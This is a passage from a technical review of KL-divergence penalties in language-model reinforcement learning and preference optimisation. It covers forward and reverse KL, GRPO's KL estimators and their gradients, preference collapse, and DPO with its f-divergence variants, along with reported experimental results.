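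The policy maximises only reward on the learning set and minimises only divergence from the reference on the preservation set. With the forward KL, the preservation objective means training on stored, correct answers from the reference. The method is therefore closer to rehearsing old material than to maximising a penalised reward, and neither of the optimal policies derived earlier describes its result.

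In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained to write SQL database queries. The Bird test resembles the training data, while the Spider test uses different kinds of databases. The table gives percentage accuracy for a single answer and for 16 attempts.

| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
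| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On Bird, the reverse and forward versions have almost the same pass@16, and both beat training without a penalty. This is evidence against the claim that a reverse penalty speeds up the loss of diversity, at least on the task being trained. The forward version has a clear advantage on Spider and a larger one on mathematics, which wasn't part of the training. The average pass@k score on mathematics fell from 60.4 to 48.5 with the reverse KL but was 61.0 with the forward KL. The main benefit of the forward KL therefore seems to be less forgetting.

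Training on mathematics raised average pass@k over seven tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but lowered it for Llama. Qwen's average rose from 65.4 to 68.0 with the reverse KL, 70.4 with the forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon. Llama's fell from 55.1 to 49.6, 54.4 and 54.2 respectively. The forward KL and Jensen–Shannon both did better than the reverse KL for both models.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* introduces CoKL, a method that keeps only the part of the forward KL that compares proportions within the correct answers. The optimal policy is then always correct and preserves the reference's proportions among correct answers exactly, so in the example it uses algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25%.

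The first experiment used a small network that learned many problems at once, with the reward and penalty calculated exactly instead of estimated from samples. At about 96% accuracy, CoKL covered more of the correct answers than the entropy, reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties did. Since there was no sampling noise, some of the differences probably came from sharing parameters across problems.

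They then trained language models on mathematics, followed by general conversation, and measured how much mathematical skill remained. On their scale, 100 is the score before the conversation training, and 0 is the score after conversation training without a penalty. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 26 under the reverse KL, 73 under the forward KL and 75 under CoKL. The 4-billion-parameter model scored −340, 45 and 46. The forward versions retained more skill, but −340 means that the reverse penalty did much worse than no penalty, which suggests that something besides the direction of the KL went wrong in that run.

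### Fitting a target directly

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) fit the policy to a chosen target distribution, the reference with all incorrect answers removed. This target is also CoKL's optimum and the limit of the Gibbs policy as β approaches zero. The fit uses an α-divergence, which gives a forward fit at α = 0 and a reverse fit at α = 1.

The α-DPG method rewards a correct answer according to the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the current policy. When α is low, a correct answer receives a much larger reward if the policy gives it less often than the target does. When α is close to 1, all correct answers receive almost the same reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

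A model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tested on 200 others with 256 attempts at each. Training with α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods, while α = 0.999 roughly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt. The methods that did best on a single attempt generally had a lower pass@256. On one theorem, GRPO without a penalty produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

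GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) also preserved most of the reference model's abilities. Like α-DPG with α = 0.25, it could no longer prove only three of the theorems that the reference model could sometimes prove. Penalty strength therefore matters in practice as well as in the formulas. These results come from one model and one type of task, and the researchers had to cap the rewards because training was unstable at low α.

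Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, fit the policy to a target within each group of sampled responses. The target gives each response a share proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature. Their method, DMPO, adds the squared difference between these shares and the policy's own to the usual training loss. It computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token to avoid favouring short responses.

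DMPO's target doesn't include the reference, so equally good responses get equal shares even if the reference strongly prefers one of them. In this respect DMPO is more like MARA than α-DPG. The target is also fairly flat: with rewards from 0 to 1.1 and a temperature of 1, a perfect response gets only about three times the share of a useless one. The method therefore relies on the ordinary reward term to remove bad responses.

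On a set of difficult optimisation problems, such as finding short routes between cities, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% of the quality of reference solutions, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO scored 38.4%. On six mathematics tests, average accuracy was 44.5% with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO.

The researchers credit these gains to an approximate forward fit, but their other results make this explanation doubtful. On the image version, replacing the squared difference with a Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a quality of 38.6%, almost the same as GRPO. DMPO's policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's during training, meaning it was less random. The experiments show that DMPO finds better solutions, but they are weaker evidence that it finds more varied ones.

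These findings conflict less than the explanations for them. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the optimal policy, while Kruszewski and colleagues consider the target sound and attribute the loss to the divergence used to fit it. With binary rewards and a weak penalty, both groups describe nearly the same optimum. They disagree about whether it is enough to keep the reference policy's proportions among correct answers, or whether rare correct answers should become more common.

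The experiments don't show whether the loss of diversity comes from the training path or the network's limits. Kruszewski and colleagues propose testing this by starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model is more diverse than one trained at a high α from the start, the training path matters. If the two are equally diverse, the network's limits are the more likely cause.

### Preference collapse

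Diversity can also mean representing people who disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer tea to coffee and the reference policy suggests each equally often. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these preferences perfectly gives tea a reward 0.85 higher than coffee. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy suggests tea 99.98% of the time and the forward-KL policy suggests it 94% of the time.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They argue that KL-regularised training is biased even with a perfect reward model, because the trained policy inherits the reference policy's preferences. They also show that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

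In their account, a policy matches people's preferences if each response's probability is proportional to exp(r(y)). The Gibbs policy meets this condition when β = 1 and the reference is uniform. If the reference instead suggested tea 80% of the time, the Gibbs policy at β = 1 would suggest it 90% of the time. A different β could correct the result for one prompt, but other prompts would generally need other values.

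To find a better regulariser, GX-Chen and colleagues ask which function of a response's probability would produce a matching policy for every reward. This leads to a differential equation whose solution is −log π(y), apart from less important terms. The average of −log π(y) over the policy's responses is the entropy, so the new objective is the average reward plus the entropy with a weight of exactly 1. They point out that entropy bonuses can also cause collapse, but that happens when the entropy's weight is small compared with differences in reward.

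An entropy bonus acts like a uniform reference, which is useless for language, so Xiao and colleagues apply their method only to responses that resemble natural language. They measure success by the KL divergence between the trained policy and the preferences implied by the reward model. Their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

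Matching preferences is a more natural goal for questions of taste than for questions of fact. If 30% of labellers choose a wrong answer, a model that matches them will give it to some users. The number of possible wordings also affects the result. If there were ten equally good ways to suggest coffee and only one to suggest tea, a policy that matched preferences between individual responses would suggest tea 19% of the time, even though 70% of people prefer it.

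## What the training gradient optimises

Training samples responses, uses them to estimate a gradient (the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the objective fastest) and takes a small step in that direction, rather than computing either optimal policy directly. The policy a run approaches therefore depends on the gradient the code estimates. In several widely used programs, this has not been the gradient of the objective the developers wrote down.

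### Penalties and fits

The reverse-penalised objective is a constant minus β·KL(π‖π*), where π* is the Gibbs policy. Its gradient is −β times that of KL(π‖π*), so each gradient ascent step on the objective is a descent step on KL(π‖π*), however far the policy is from π*.

The forward penalty has no such counterpart. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proves that its gradient is not the gradient of a forward fit to any fixed target. Suppose there were such a target, h. If π(y) increases slightly, −KL(h‖π) changes at the rate h(y)/π(y), while the forward-penalised objective changes at the rate r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y). The two rates may differ by a scale factor and by a constant c that is the same for every response, because probabilities must sum to one. Taking the scale factor as 1 and multiplying by π(y) gives

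h(y) = β·π_ref(y) + (r(y) + c)·π(y).

The right-hand side changes whenever the policy does, unless all the rewards are equal, so h can't be fixed.

A forward fit to π_fwd would reach the same policy as the forward-penalised objective, but by a different path. The running example shows this if each response has one adjustable score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training starts from the reference with β = 0.5. The first gradient step on the penalised objective changes the scores of A, B and C in proportion to (−0.150, 0.075, 0.075). The first step of the forward fit changes them in proportion to (−0.328, −0.052, 0.380), so B's score falls instead of rising.

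Training starts at the reference policy, where the gradient of either KL penalty is zero, so the first gradient step is the same with a reverse penalty, a forward penalty or no penalty.

A forward-KL fit to the Gibbs policy is supervised training on responses drawn from that policy. Its gradient is the average of ∇log π(y) over those responses, so each step makes them more likely. However, these responses are hard to draw. Methods such as STaR and RAFT generate responses, keep those with high rewards and train on them. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret these methods as approximate versions of the forward-KL fit.

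If the filtered responses come from the current policy instead of the reference, the target changes as the policy changes. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, a forward-KL fit to the current policy's correct answers maximises the logarithm of the success rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the success rate itself. For a single prompt, the two gradients point the same way, but the logarithm divides the gradient by the success rate, so a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight it has in ordinary reinforcement learning.

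### When the direction of a fit matters

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the network can't match the target or when training stops early. A fully flexible model trained to the optimum reaches its target with either direction.

Suppose, for example, that a restricted network can't tell two prompts apart and must use one distribution over three responses for both. The target is (0.949, 0.05, 0.001) for one prompt and (0.001, 0.05, 0.949) for the other. The best forward fit is the average of the targets, (0.475, 0.05, 0.475). The best reverse fit is their normalised geometric mean, (0.276, 0.448, 0.276). It gives the middle response the highest probability, even though that response has a probability of only 0.05 under both targets, because each of the other two has a probability of only 0.001 under one of them.

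Early stopping matters most for rare responses. In the earlier example, the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts and the Gibbs policy at β = 0.1 solves it about 2% of the time. When training starts from the reference, the forward fit's initial gradient on the correct answer's score is about 2,000 times the reverse fit's. The reverse fit barely moves at first because it averages over the policy's own responses, which almost never include the correct one. The forward fit avoids this slow start, but finding the correct answers it trains on still takes work.

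The reverse and forward fits also differ in how noisy their gradient estimates are. A reverse fit weights each sampled response by the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the target. When the policy matches the target, every weight is zero, so the estimated gradient is zero for any sample, while a forward fit's estimate is still noisy. Far from the target, the log-ratios can be large, and there is no limit to how much noisier the reverse fit can be than the forward fit. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove both results for distillation, in which the target is another model.

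### Three estimates of the reverse KL

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over all responses, so programs estimate it from samples. John Schulman described three estimators in a short online note that became a standard reference. With w = π(y)/π_ref(y) and y drawn from the policy, they are

- k1 = log w;
- k2 = ½·(log w)²;
- k3 = 1/w − 1 + log w.

The average of k1 is the reverse KL by definition. k3 has the same average because 1/w averages to 1 under the policy. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it usually varies less. k2 is biased, but only slightly when the policy is close to the reference.

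In the earlier example, the reference probabilities are 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", and the policy assigns 0.5 to each. The values of k1 are then −0.588 for "yes" and 1.609 for "no", and those of k3 are 0.212 and 0.809. The k3 values are closer together, but both k1 and k3 average 0.511. The average of k2 is 0.734.

A good estimate of the KL's value doesn't necessarily give a good estimate of its gradient. For any quantity g(y) that depends on the policy,

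∇E_π[g] = E_π[g·∇log π] + E_π[∇g].

The first term accounts for the change in which responses the policy gives, and the second for the change in g on each response. A program that puts g in the loss and differentiates it on sampled responses computes only the second term, because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed. A program that subtracts g from the reward and treats g as a constant computes only the first term.

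| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient when placed in the loss | Average gradient when placed in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | reverse KL | zero | that of the reverse KL |
| k2 | approximately the reverse KL | that of the reverse KL | that of neither KL |
| k3 | reverse KL | that of the forward KL | that of the reverse KL minus the forward KL |

The k1 row follows because ∇log π averages to zero under the policy, so differentiating k1 adds noise to training but no penalty. Differentiating k2 gives log w·∇log π, which averages to the correct gradient of the reverse KL even though k2 itself is biased.

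For k3, the derivation takes three lines:

E_π[∇k3] = E_π[∇(π_ref/π)] + E_π[∇log π]

= −E_π[(π_ref/π)·∇log π] + 0

= −E_ref[∇log π] = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

The last line holds because weighting the policy's responses by π_ref/π gives an average over the reference's responses. In the yes/no example, differentiating k2 with respect to the score of "no" gives 0.549, which is the gradient of the reverse KL. Differentiating k3 gives 0.4, which is the gradient of the forward KL.

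Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this regularising effect incidental. The term 1/w − 1 is there only to reduce variance. Multiplying it by any constant leaves the average value of the estimate unchanged but multiplies the gradient by that constant. A constant of 2 doubles the strength of the penalty, and a constant of 0 removes it.

Putting k3 in the reward is worse, because the resulting gradient penalises the reverse KL but rewards the forward KL, which grows without limit as the policy's probability of a response the reference gives approaches zero. If the policy in the yes/no example gives "no" with probability 0.001, k3 for "no" is 94.4. When the policy samples "no", it therefore receives a large penalty and learns to give that answer even less often, although "no" is already 100 times rarer than under the reference.

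### The policy that GRPO approaches

DeepSeek's original version of GRPO put k3 in the loss, and other open-source projects copied this. For whole responses, training with this code converges to the forward-KL policy, even though its developers meant to penalise the reverse KL. Tang and Munos confirmed this in a simulation with 100 possible responses. As they used more samples per update, the policy trained with k3 moved steadily closer to β·π_ref/(λ − r), while its distance from the Gibbs policy levelled off. They call KL(π_ref‖π) the "reverse" KL, so in their terms GRPO has a reverse penalty.

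GRPO also changes the reward. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policy at which the updates stop. For large groups it is

π(y) = βσ·π_ref(y)/(E[r] + βσ − r(y)),

where E[r] and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the final policy. This is the forward-KL policy with penalty strength βσ instead of β.

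The penalty therefore weakens as the policy becomes more consistent. With rewards of 0 and 1, the final success rate is at least 1/(1 + β²), compared with at least 1 − β under an ordinary forward penalty. If the reference solves a problem 20% of the time and β = 0.1, the success rate is 99.4%, compared with 92% under the ordinary penalty. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a popular training library, it is at least 99.8% for any problem that the reference can solve at all. For groups of two, only the ranking of the rewards matters, because the better response always gets +1 and the worse one −1.

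Vojnovic and Yun also correct the gradient to that of the reverse KL by multiplying k3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the samples. When the two policies are the same, the ratio equals 1 and leaves the value of the estimate unchanged, but the ratio's gradient, ∇log π, supplies the missing first term. Obtaining the ordinary Gibbs policy also requires removing the division by the standard deviation.

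DeepSeek adopted a correction of this kind in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhang and Ba point out that the ratio both corrects for samples from an older policy and changes the direction of the KL. They write the second effect as multiplication by π divided by a frozen copy of itself, which is always 1 but still has a gradient. They also give a sampled estimator whose value and gradient are both those of the forward KL, for developers who want that penalty.

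### Single tokens and whole responses

Most training code applies these estimators to each token and adds up the results. For the reverse KL, this omits each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, which depends on the text before them. The weight on a token's ∇log π should include the log-ratios of that token and every later one, but a token-by-token loss includes only the token's own. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes FRPO, which restores the later terms by subtracting β times their sum from GRPO's normalised reward.

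Another difference with k3 is that the token-level loss measures the forward KL after text that the policy has written, whereas the forward KL between whole responses averages over text that the reference would write. Suppose the reference begins a reply in a certain way one time in a million, the policy does so half the time, and their continuations differ by 5 nats of forward KL. Those 5 nats have a weight of one in a million in the whole-response forward KL and one half in the token-level loss.

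The token-level version therefore restrains what the policy writes after an unusual opening, which the whole-response forward penalty hardly does. The token-level gradient ignores how the opening affects later penalties, so only the penalty on the opening's own tokens discourages it.

If we can adjust the distribution after each prefix separately, training stops when each next-token distribution is a forward-KL policy with strength β, where the reward for each token is the average future reward after it. For whole responses, the strength after a beginning s was β/w(s). In the earlier example of safe and risky approaches, the policy chooses the risky approach 90% of the time in both versions, but it succeeds 94% of the time in the per-token version and 97% in the whole-response version. The difference would be much larger after the one-in-a-million opening, where w(s) is 500,000. The whole-response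 formula may therefore overstate the danger of very rare bad responses in GRPO-style training.

### Experiments with estimators and directions

In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with k1 or k3 in the reward or the loss. They tried four values of β from 0.05 to 1. Putting k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. Putting k1 in the loss made some runs unstable, probably because it adds noise without a penalty. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss.

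At β = 0.05, Qwen scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Shah and colleagues attribute the gains to the unbiased gradient. But k1 in the reward penalises the reverse KL of whole responses, while k3 in the loss penalises a token-level forward KL, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction. The same β may also restrain the policy by different amounts under the two methods, which matters because both gave better results at lower values of β.

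When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on similar problems at β = 0.001, the correct reverse-KL gradient and the gradient of k3 gave nearly the same reward at each KL divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two gradients to agree in direction. The results differed when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL between the two models, while the k3 gradient made little progress. However, measuring reverse KL favours the correct gradient, which is designed to reduce it.

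*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compares reverse and forward KL within its own method, which includes the later terms for both. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and k3-type estimators, the average pass@16 over six mathematics tests was 52.4% for reverse KL and 47.8% for forward KL. Reverse KL scored higher on five of the six. When a rough estimate of the average future penalty was subtracted as a baseline, which should mainly affect noise, the scores fell to 47.9% and 46.4%. Because this change reduced the gap from 4.6 to 1.5 points, the results are weak evidence for either direction.

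The same paper tests where to put the penalty. The table gives average pass@16 over the six tests.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| GRPO, penalty in the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| FRPO | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

Putting the KL in GRPO's reward made all three models collapse, whereas Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward worked best. GRPO's normalisation probably explains the conflict. When every response in a group is correct, only the KL terms differ, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels β. Even a tiny penalty then has as much influence as the reward would have had. Shah and colleagues used a method that subtracts the average reward of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

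Zhang and Ba found the opposite result on the direction of the KL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. At each position, they computed the KL exactly for the most likely tokens and used one sampled token to represent the rest. Average accuracy over seven tests was 42.3% with the forward KL and 36.4% with the reverse KL. The forward KL also kept the policy more random for most of training.

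Adding a term that moves probability from the most likely tokens to rarer ones raised the reverse version's accuracy to 42.5% and left the forward version's almost unchanged at 42.4%. The forward KL's advantage therefore seems to come from keeping the policy random, which developers can achieve in other ways. k3, whose gradient also has the forward direction, reached only 34.8%, so reducing the noise in the estimate made a larger difference than the choice of direction.

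Zhang and Ba prefer token-level penalties for reasoning, where responses are long and rewards are reliable, because they find that whole-response penalties don't help there. Their main evidence is that WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty and a moving reference, scored 10.6%, while GRPO scored 31.2%. This compares two complete methods, so the gap may not come from the penalty alone, and FRPO's results with the 30-billion-parameter model are evidence against their finding.

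Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both divergences during training in *ARMOR*. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty until its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, peaked. They then continued training from that model, using it as the reference, with β between 0.001 and 1. Without a penalty, the score declined after the peak. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed this decline, while β = 1 stopped both the decline and any further improvement. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL.

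The pattern is more likely to arise because the k2 and k3 estimators both use only text written by the policy. If the policy stops beginning its answers in a certain way, neither estimator has samples from which to measure what it has lost. The researchers blame the mode-seeking nature of the reverse KL, but this can't be the whole explanation. Their main runs put k3 in the loss, which gives a forward-KL gradient at each token, and runs with k2, which gives the reverse-KL gradient, showed the same pattern.

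Their remedy fits this explanation. Adding one correct response from the reference to each group prevented the decline. A true forward penalty on whole responses also requires sampling from the reference, but it would include incorrect responses too.

### Clipping, noise and early stopping

Even with the right gradient, a run may stop far from the optimum, because most runs end after a fixed number of updates or when a validation score stops improving. The two penalties have the same gradient at the reference and nearly the same gradient close to it, so a short run may not show which one the developer chose.

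GRPO also clips its updates. It usually takes several steps on each batch of samples, and once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion in the direction the reward favours, that token stops contributing to the reward gradient. With a limit of 20%, a favoured token that starts at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before this happens, but one that starts at 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. Vojnovic and Yun leave clipping out of their analysis because the old and new policies are identical once training has settled. This is reasonable for the settled policy, but clipping can still affect which responses have become common by the time a run ends.

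DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, raises the upper clipping limit and removes the KL penalty. Without the penalty, neither formula applies. When several answers tie for the highest reward, the path of training determines how the policy divides probability among them.

Random noise shifts that path in a consistent direction. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* studies a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with a reward of 1 for every response. The average update is zero, so no response is favoured on average. But the probabilities take a random walk, and under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, the policy's expected entropy falls with each step. The same argument applies if every response receives −1, and the observed entropy also fell in that case. A KL penalty to a fixed reference opposes this drift if it is strong enough relative to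 the noise.

### Resetting the reference

Many developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy. As we saw earlier, K rounds trained to the optimum under a reverse penalty of strength β give the same policy as a single such round at β/K. In the running example, two rounds at β = 0.5 give (0.072, 0.268, 0.660), the Gibbs policy for β = 0.25. Real rounds usually end before the optimum, so β/K should be read as the penalty equivalent to K complete rounds.

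Forward rounds don't combine in this way, because λ changes each round. Two rounds at β = 0.5 give the policy (0.103, 0.151, 0.746), where A is less likely than B. A single round at β = 0.221 gives C the same probability, but the policy is (0.129, 0.125, 0.746), where A is more likely than B.

Over many small rounds, the two penalties produce almost the same policy, because each round stays close to its own reference, where the penalties nearly coincide. Ten forward rounds at β = 5 give about (0.28, 0.37, 0.36), close to the Gibbs policy at β = 0.5, which is (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). A single forward round at β = 0.5 gives (0.27, 0.25, 0.48). A developer who uses a forward penalty but resets the reference often therefore gets roughly an exponential reweighting of the original model.

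Zhang and Ba use a running average of the policy's past parameters as the reference, so it moves continuously. This limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it eventually goes. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the moving reference raised GRPO's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 50.3% to 52.8%. On the search task, it raised accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%.

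## Solving for the reward: direct preference optimisation

Preference training by reinforcement learning first fits a reward model and then samples from the policy throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both steps and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, as in ordinary supervised learning. The Gibbs formula gives the optimal policy for a given reward, and DPO rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the policy.

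### Cancelling the normaliser

Rearranging the Gibbs formula, as in the earlier proof that it is optimal, gives

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

We can't compute Z, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. With w for the probability ratio π/π_ref,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β·log w(a) − β·log w(b)).

DPO fits this formula to the comparisons by adjusting the policy's parameters. Its loss for each pair is

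−log σ(β·log w(y⁺) − β·log w(y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response that people preferred and y⁻ is the other one. A program only has to compute the probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference. The policy doubles as a reward model, with an implied reward of β·log w(y).

In principle, this does not restrict the choice of reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that we can add a constant to any reward to make Z equal to 1, and that some policy's implied reward is then exactly this shifted reward.

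For each pair, the gradient pushes the probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down, although a step can still make y⁺ less likely because the two responses share the network's parameters. The strength of the push is proportional to the probability the current model assigns to the wrong preference. Without this weighting, the language model degenerated. In the original tests, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The largest models tested had 6 billion parameters.

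### The same inversion for other penalties

For the forward KL penalty, the optimality condition gives

r(y) = λ − β·π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ − β/w(y).

Now λ cancels, so the probability that people prefer a to b is σ(β/w(b) − β/w(a)). Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other f-divergences in *Beyond Reverse KL*. For these, r(y) = λ + β·f′(w(y)), so the loss is DPO's loss with f′(w) in place of log w.

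The table shows the implied reward at β = 0.1, relative to a response whose probability hasn't changed.

| Change in probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as likely | +0.230 | +0.090 |
| Doubled | +0.069 | +0.050 |
| Halved | −0.069 | −0.100 |
| One tenth as likely | −0.230 | −0.900 |

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved the probability of the other. The implied reward gap is 0.139 under the reverse formula and 0.150 under the forward one, so both predict that people choose the preferred response about 54% of the time. But the halving accounts for half of the reverse gap and two thirds of the forward gap.

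The two formulas differ more as the reward gap grows. Under the forward formula, no response can have an implied reward more than β above that of an unchanged response. For a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1, the policy must therefore cut the worse response to less than a tenth of its reference probability, however much it raises the probability of the better one. The reverse formula requires the odds between the two to change by a factor of 22,026, but the policy can achieve this by raising the better response's probability, lowering the worse one's, or both.

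The forward loss also divides the gradient of each response's log-probability by w. Once the better response's probability has doubled and the worse one's has halved, the loss pushes the worse response's log-probability down four times as hard as it pushes the better one's up.

### When the inversion is valid

The inversion works only if the optimal policy gives every response positive probability. Wang and colleagues required f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero. Both KL penalties meet this condition, but the χ² penalty doesn't. In the running example at β = 0.1, the χ² penalty's optimal policy is (0, 0.375, 0.625), and it would stay the same for any value of A's reward up to 0.375. We therefore can't recover A's reward from the policy, which is why χPO adds a KL term.

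*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for smooth f whose slope has a limit at zero, the exact condition is that f′(w) goes to minus infinity as w approaches zero. The function f needn't be convex. The paper's method, SquaredPO, uses f(w) = ½·(log w)², which implies a reward of β·log(w)/w.

Without convexity, however, two different probability ratios can imply the same reward, so a policy can fit the preferences perfectly without being the optimal one. SquaredPO's implied reward, for example, rises until a response is about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and then falls.

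### The 2023 comparison of divergences

Wang and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They measured how accurately each model identified the preferred response, and sampled 25 responses per prompt to measure diversity. One measure of diversity, distinct-2, is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

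| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

They interpret this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity. But guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the forward model had learned little about the preferences, which may be the main reason it was more diverse. The table has one result per divergence, so we can't tell from it whether the reverse KL with a larger β would have done just as well.

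When GPT-4 judged the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Jensen–Shannon beat the reverse KL despite having slightly lower accuracy. The α-divergences did slightly better than the forward KL.

The researchers also prove that training can raise a model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and accuracy, by at most 2·√(2·KL). Since calibration error can't exceed 1, this bound is uninformative once the KL reaches 0.125 nats. In their experiments, a larger β limited the increase.

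Later comparisons mostly used reinforcement learning, and they disagree about which direction works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* suggests that the forward KL did worse in its mathematics runs because it keeps the policy too random for that task. None of these comparisons tests the forward version of DPO, which divides gradients by w and never samples from the policy.

### A reverse penalty with a forward fit

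DPO's penalty is a reverse KL, but Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, showed that its loss corresponds to a forward fit to the Gibbs policy. To see why, suppose we draw K responses from the reference and have a reward for each. We give each response a target share proportional to exp(r/β) and a policy share proportional to w. The natural extension of DPO to K responses minimises

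−Σ (target share)·log(policy share),

which, apart from a constant, is the KL divergence with the target first. Weighting samples from the reference by exp(r/β) turns them into samples from the Gibbs policy π*. As K grows, the gradient therefore approaches that of KL(π*‖π).

Standard DPO multiplies the log-ratios by β instead of dividing the rewards by it. It therefore fits a blend of the policy and the reference, proportional to π^β·π_ref^(1−β), to the Gibbs policy for β = 1. Both scalings have the same optimal π.

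This is consistent because the penalty defines the target and the loss determines how training approaches it. The direction of the fit matters when the model can't represent the target, as in the earlier example of a network that couldn't tell two prompts apart.

Ji and colleagues' alternative, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), swaps the two distributions in DPO's KL divergence so that the policy's comes first. As the number of sampled responses, K, grows, EXO's gradient comes to point in the same direction as the gradient of the reverse-penalised objective, even if the model can't represent the optimal policy.

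With only a pair and a label, the target shares would be 1 and 0, which would make EXO's divergence infinite, so Ji and colleagues use 1 − ε and ε. EXO therefore differs from DPO in its target as well as in the direction of the fit. For a single comparison, DPO's loss keeps falling as the implied reward gap grows, while EXO's is lowest at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 4.6 for ε = 0.01. This gives EXO some built-in protection against overfitting.

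If 73% of people prefer one response to another, the true reward gap is 1, and DPO recovers it given enough comparisons. The pairwise version of EXO converges to a gap of about 2.1 when ε = 0.01, so EXO's exactness doesn't carry over to pairs.

The researchers tested both methods with Pythia 2.8B. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's output to the reference model's, and to the response people preferred in the dataset.

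| Method | Summaries, vs reference model | Summaries, vs preferred response | Dialogue, vs reference model | Dialogue, vs preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 57.0% | 30.5% | 58.0% | 37.0% |
| EXO, pairs | 83.0% | 55.0% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| DPO, reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |
| EXO, reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% | 83.5% | 60.0% |
| PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% | 66.5% | 52.0% |

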